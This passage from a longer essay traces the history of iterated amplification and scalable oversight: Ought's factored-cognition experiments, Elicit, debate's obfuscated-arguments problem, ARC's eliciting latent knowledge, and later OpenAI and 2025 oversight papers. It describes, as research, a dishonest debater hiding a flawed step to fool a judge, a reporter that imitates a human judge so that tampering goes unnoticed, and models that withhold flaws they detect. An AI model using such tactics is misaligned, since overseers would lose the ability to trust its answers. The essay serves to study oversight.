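Ought collected 2,722 judgments on 49 complete trees, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones. Participants who saw only the claim did no better than chance, guessing correctly for 20 of the dataset's 51 claims. The table shows the results after Ought tuned the scoring to accept as many true claims as possible while keeping more than 80% of accepted claims true.

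| What participants judged | Claims accepted | Accepted claims that were true | True claims accepted | Claims classified correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 11 | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims and quotations | 11 | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Rejecting every claim would have been right about half the time, so 69% is a modest improvement. It also overstates performance, because Ought tuned the scoring after seeing the judgments, separately for each row. For the last row, the best rule passed a step if nearly the lowest rating anyone gave it was above 23%. With a more ordinary rule, which used the 25th percentile of the ratings and a pass mark of 50%, only 60% of the accepted claims were true, and it classified 59% of all claims correctly.

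Ought called the method brittle and attributed this to wide disagreement among participants about the same step. It also said the results did not show whether the deeper trees did significantly better than the shallow ones. That comparison matters because amplification needs deeper trees to handle harder questions.

Under the scoring rule that Ought used to study mistakes, judges accepted nine false claims, and in eight of those cases they had overlooked missing evidence. In another common kind of mistake, a quotation was misleading without its context. One false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists, and the supporting quotations called the characters "kids" and "brats". The full review, which mentioned that one of them was a college graduate, made it clear that the reviewer meant immature people in their twenties, but the second expert could not show this in a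 quotation of 200 characters.

Ought put the problem in terms of probability. Given only the quotation *q*, a reader might think the claim *S* more than 60% likely, but given the full text *t* as well, less than 10%:

P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6, but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1.

Shah's review had described the same objection to factored cognition, that some thinking requires holding a large context in mind at once. The problem had already appeared with Ought's reviews, which were only about 5,000 characters long.

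Ought thought that larger trees would help, but they would also need much more reliable judgments. The deeper trees averaged 4.2 steps, and 42% of the true claims passed. If each step was equally likely to pass, independently of the others, that likelihood was about 81%. At that rate, fewer than 2% of true claims would pass in a tree with 20 steps. Each step would have to pass about 96% of the time to bring the share back to 42%. Simpler steps might achieve this, and Ought wanted to try them but had not yet done so.

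None of this shows that factored cognition is false. In eight of the 12 cases where judges rejected a true claim, mistakes by the experts who wrote the arguments contributed substantially. A successful experiment could have supported the hypothesis, but a disappointing result could equally be due to the participants, the instructions or the choice of film reviews.

### From experiments to Elicit

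Ought hoped to move on to trees five levels deep and to claims about whole collections of books. Wei Dai, whose post on "Christiano-like" strategies appeared in Larks' 2018 edition, later asked in a comment on Evans's announcement whether the January 2020 update had been the last. He could find nothing more recent and asked what that implied for factored cognition.

Ought had turned to forecasting tools and then to Elicit, which uses language models to help with research tasks such as literature reviews. In *Ought's theory of change*, Stuhlmüller and Byun (April 2022) described the organisation as "an applied machine learning lab". In the 2021 edition, Larks wrote about both kinds of factored cognition in the past tense. Larks listed one paper for Ought, a benchmark for classifying text from a few examples, and tagged it "Capabilities".

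A reader commenting on that edition was confused about what Elicit had to do with alignment. One of Ought's co-founders replied that Elicit was "our bet on the compositional approach", meaning that developers would train AI on parts of a task that people can understand, rather than end to end. The co-founder saw this as a natural continuation of the earlier experiments, because language models could now do the small jobs that had previously needed people. For example, to find out whether a medical trial used a placebo, Elicit could pick out the paragraphs about placebos, check whether each one showed that there was a placebo, and then check whether the participants knew which group they were in.

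Ought also built a product so that it could take its tasks from what users needed. In its experiments with people, choosing a suitable task had been about as hard as choosing a way to split it up. When an experiment failed, the staff could not tell whether they had picked the wrong task or splitting it up did not work.

Larks and the co-founder agree about what Ought was doing but disagree about its purpose. Ought's later work, including its release of a software library and tutorial for factored cognition with language models, gives some support to the co-founder's description. Ought's work on Elicit belongs in the narrow count to the extent that it was finding out which tasks can be split up, but most of the work of building and running a product does not. The co-founder didn't mention distillation, and without that step Elicit tests only half of iterated amplification.

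The label soon changed as well. By 2023, Elicit had separated from Ought, and Gavin listed "pioneering process supervision" as one of the two main ways Elicit was meant to affect AI safety. Process supervision, which means supervising how a system reaches an answer, is the approach Larsen and Lifland had listed for Ought. Splitting up a task is one way to make that process visible, but someone searching for "amplification" or "factored cognition" might not find work labelled "process supervision".

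### Obfuscated arguments

At OpenAI, Barnes and Christiano's experiments with debate ran into a problem with long arguments, which they called the obfuscated arguments problem. Suppose that a dishonest debater defends a false answer with an argument of 100 steps. Exactly one step is wrong, and neither debater can tell which. The debate might then go like this:

1. The honest debater knows that the answer is false, perhaps from a different line of reasoning, and has to point to a bad step.
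2. Every step looks 99% likely to be right, so the honest debater can only guess, and misses 99 times out of 100.
3. The judge checks the chosen step, finds nothing wrong with it, and sides with the dishonest debater.

The judge could be told to distrust long arguments, but honest debaters would then lose when defending true answers that need them. The dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the mistake is, and only has to find an argument in which it is well hidden. Debate had depended on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, but in these cases lying is easier.

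Barnes and Christiano concluded that such arguments could come up quite often. They would make Ought's film-review method fail, because a judge looking at each step alone would pass all 100 and accept the claim. They would also be a problem for amplification, in which a person combines sub-answers that each seem sound. Larks therefore had reason to tag the write-up Amplification in the 2021 edition, even though the experiments were on debate.

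### Christiano and eliciting latent knowledge

Christiano had acknowledged weaknesses in his agenda from the start. In *Prize for probable problems*, he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach, centred on iterated amplification, was doomed. He wrote that it had "a huge number of possible problems and missing pieces" and that he wanted to hear about fatal problems early.

Christiano left OpenAI around the end of 2020 and founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. That December, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) described the problem he had moved to, which ARC called "central to alignment".

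Their example is an AI system that guards a diamond. One part, the predictor, forecasts what a security camera will show after each possible plan, and the system carries out plans whose forecasts look good to people. Some plans might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor has to take this into account to forecast the picture correctly, so in some sense it has the information that the diamond is gone. Developers could train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

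People can supply correct answers only for situations they understand, and two different reporters would do equally well on those. The direct translator passes on what the predictor knows, while the human simulator works out what a person watching the video would believe. Their answers differ only when the tampering is too subtle for a person to notice, which is when an honest answer matters most. In *AI alignment research links*, Karnofsky worried that a human simulator would be hard to detect by experiment, because a model that had learned to answer like a human judge could pass many tests.

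Christiano and colleagues discussed amplification in the report as a possible solution. AI assistants trained by amplification, debate or recursive reward modelling could help people understand more complicated plans and label harder cases correctly. They said these methods had many potential problems, and that there might be no workable way to train such assistants safely. But for the sake of argument they assumed that the methods worked and that the assistants honestly helped people do science much faster.

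They argued that this would still not be enough. Gradient descent, the usual way to train a neural network, makes many small adjustments that reduce the network's errors. It might produce a predictor that uses information people and their assistants could work out only with far more computation. For instance, a future version of AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, might be much cheaper to train than a model that can explain why a protein folds as it does. Developers with a limited budget would then have a predictor that used information nobody could check. A reporter that simulated a person with assistants would pass every test the developers could set and still miss some tampering.

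Christiano and colleagues also considered imitative generalisation, which searches for the change to people's picture of the world that would most improve their predictions. This could close the gap between science and gradient descent. But the picture that predicted best might not include familiar things such as diamonds and robbers, and then people couldn't use it to say whether the diamond was safe.

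According to the report, Christiano changed problems because, after spending time on the obstacles to debate and amplification, he thought the most severe difficulties would remain even if both methods worked. He had therefore not concluded that amplification would fail. He and his colleagues still used it in their reasoning, for example when they wanted a procedure that "a debate/amplification tree" could carry out given enough time. But Christiano, the agenda's main author, had stopped trying to make it work, and the narrow count depended heavily on what he and a few collaborators did.

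Even the wide count doesn't include his work after this. In 2023, Gavin put ARC's theoretical research under ontology identification, the study of how an AI system's concepts correspond to people's, and put scalable oversight in a different part of the review.

ARC's standards also help explain why companies kept working on methods that Christiano had set aside. ARC wanted training strategies that would work in the worst case, so it ruled out any strategy that failed in even one plausible situation. A company that wants better supervision for the models it is training now can benefit from a method that usually works.

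### OpenAI's work in 2021 and 2022

In September 2021, Jeff Wu and colleagues at OpenAI published *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*. Their model summarised short passages of a novel, then summarised groups of those summaries, and so on until it had one summary of the whole book. People could judge each stage by reading a passage or a few summaries, without reading the novel. For about 5% of the books, the model's summary was as good as those written by people.

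Wu and colleagues described their method as a particular form of iterated amplification, with a fixed way of splitting the task and training that began with the smallest pieces. They added that it could also be seen as recursive reward modelling. By that description, the work belongs in the narrow count, although its title doesn't indicate this. It was an easy test of factored cognition, however, because a book can be divided by a fixed rule, so nobody had to find a good way to split up a hard question.

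Several of its authors had connections with Ought. In 2019, Ought thanked Wu for helping it adapt GPT-2 and Long Ouyang for regular feedback on its experiments. Another author, Nisan Stiennon, had given Ought money because he thought factored cognition was a promising approach to the alignment problem. Christiano was also an author.

In June 2022, OpenAI published *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*. Its first author, William Saunders, had led Ought's machine-learning projects. The team trained a model to point out flaws in summaries, and people who saw its critiques found about 50% more flaws than people who didn't. The paper belongs only in the wide count, because the person had one layer of help and nobody split the question into a tree. Its summary uses the phrase "AI-assisted human feedback", not "amplification". Saunders and colleagues also found signs that large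 models could detect some flaws that they left out of their critiques, a small practical example of the problem Christiano had moved to.

Two months later, in *Our approach to alignment research*, OpenAI named recursive reward modelling, debate and iterated amplification as techniques for tasks that people can't judge directly, and said its main direction was recursive reward modelling. It gave the book-summarising model as its first example of that direction, though less than a year earlier it had called the project a form of amplification. The project belongs in the narrow count under the 2021 paper's description, but probably not under the 2022 one.

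Bowman and colleagues' paper on measuring scalable oversight, released that November, included amplification in one entry in a list of techniques.

Recursive reward modelling didn't begin as a new name for amplification. The DeepMind researchers who developed it had thought amplification was quite different, more like imitating an expert's reasoning, and came to describe the two as related when they wrote their paper. One of them, Jan Leike, later joined OpenAI and co-wrote both the book and critique papers. OpenAI's choice of label may therefore reflect who was leading the work as much as any change in method.

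### Descendants in 2025 and 2026

Researchers were still working on obfuscated arguments in 2025. Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed a new form of debate in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One system, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true. The estimator can express doubt about a long argument without knowing which step is wrong, and the prover then has to show where the estimator's estimates are off.

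They proved that an honest system can win this kind of debate without needing far more computation than its opponent. The proof assumes that the answer is stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates for the subclaims don't change it much. Some long arguments don't meet this condition, and a proof can't show how often real ones do. The method is named as a form of debate, but like amplification it splits a question recursively. Irving had also co-written the 2018 paper that explained how close debate and amplification were.

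Another 2025 paper, *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* by Joshua Engels and colleagues, studied nested scalable oversight, in which a trusted system oversees a slightly stronger one, which then oversees the next. Amplification is similar in that each improved model helps train its successor. Engels and colleagues estimated how often such a chain would succeed when the strongest system was 400 points ahead on Elo, the rating scale used in chess. They put the success rate at about 52% in a debate game and below 14% in three other games.

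The 2026 paper on comprehension audits also uses the term "scalable oversight". A newcomer who looked up the definition in its references could learn about the whole problem without starting from the 2018 amplification paper.

People who think the agenda was dropped can point out that the 2018 proposal was a complete loop of amplification and distillation, and that none of the later projects described here ran that loop with people choosing how to split open-ended questions. OpenAI fixed the splitting in advance for books and used a single layer of help for critiques. Elicit split up research questions but, going by its co-founder's description, did not use repeated distillation. Anyone asking in 2022 whether people could split up hard questions well enough for amplification still had to rely heavily on Ought's inconclusive experiment with 49 film reviews.

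The case for continuity is that the loop was only a way to let people supervise systems more capable than themselves by having AI do small parts of the judging. People who had worked at or with Ought later tested this approach at OpenAI on whole novels, and at first called it amplification. Researchers also kept working on the difficulties the early experiments had exposed. On this view, the toy problems and film reviews were early tests, and researchers gave up the full loop because language models had made more practical versions possible.
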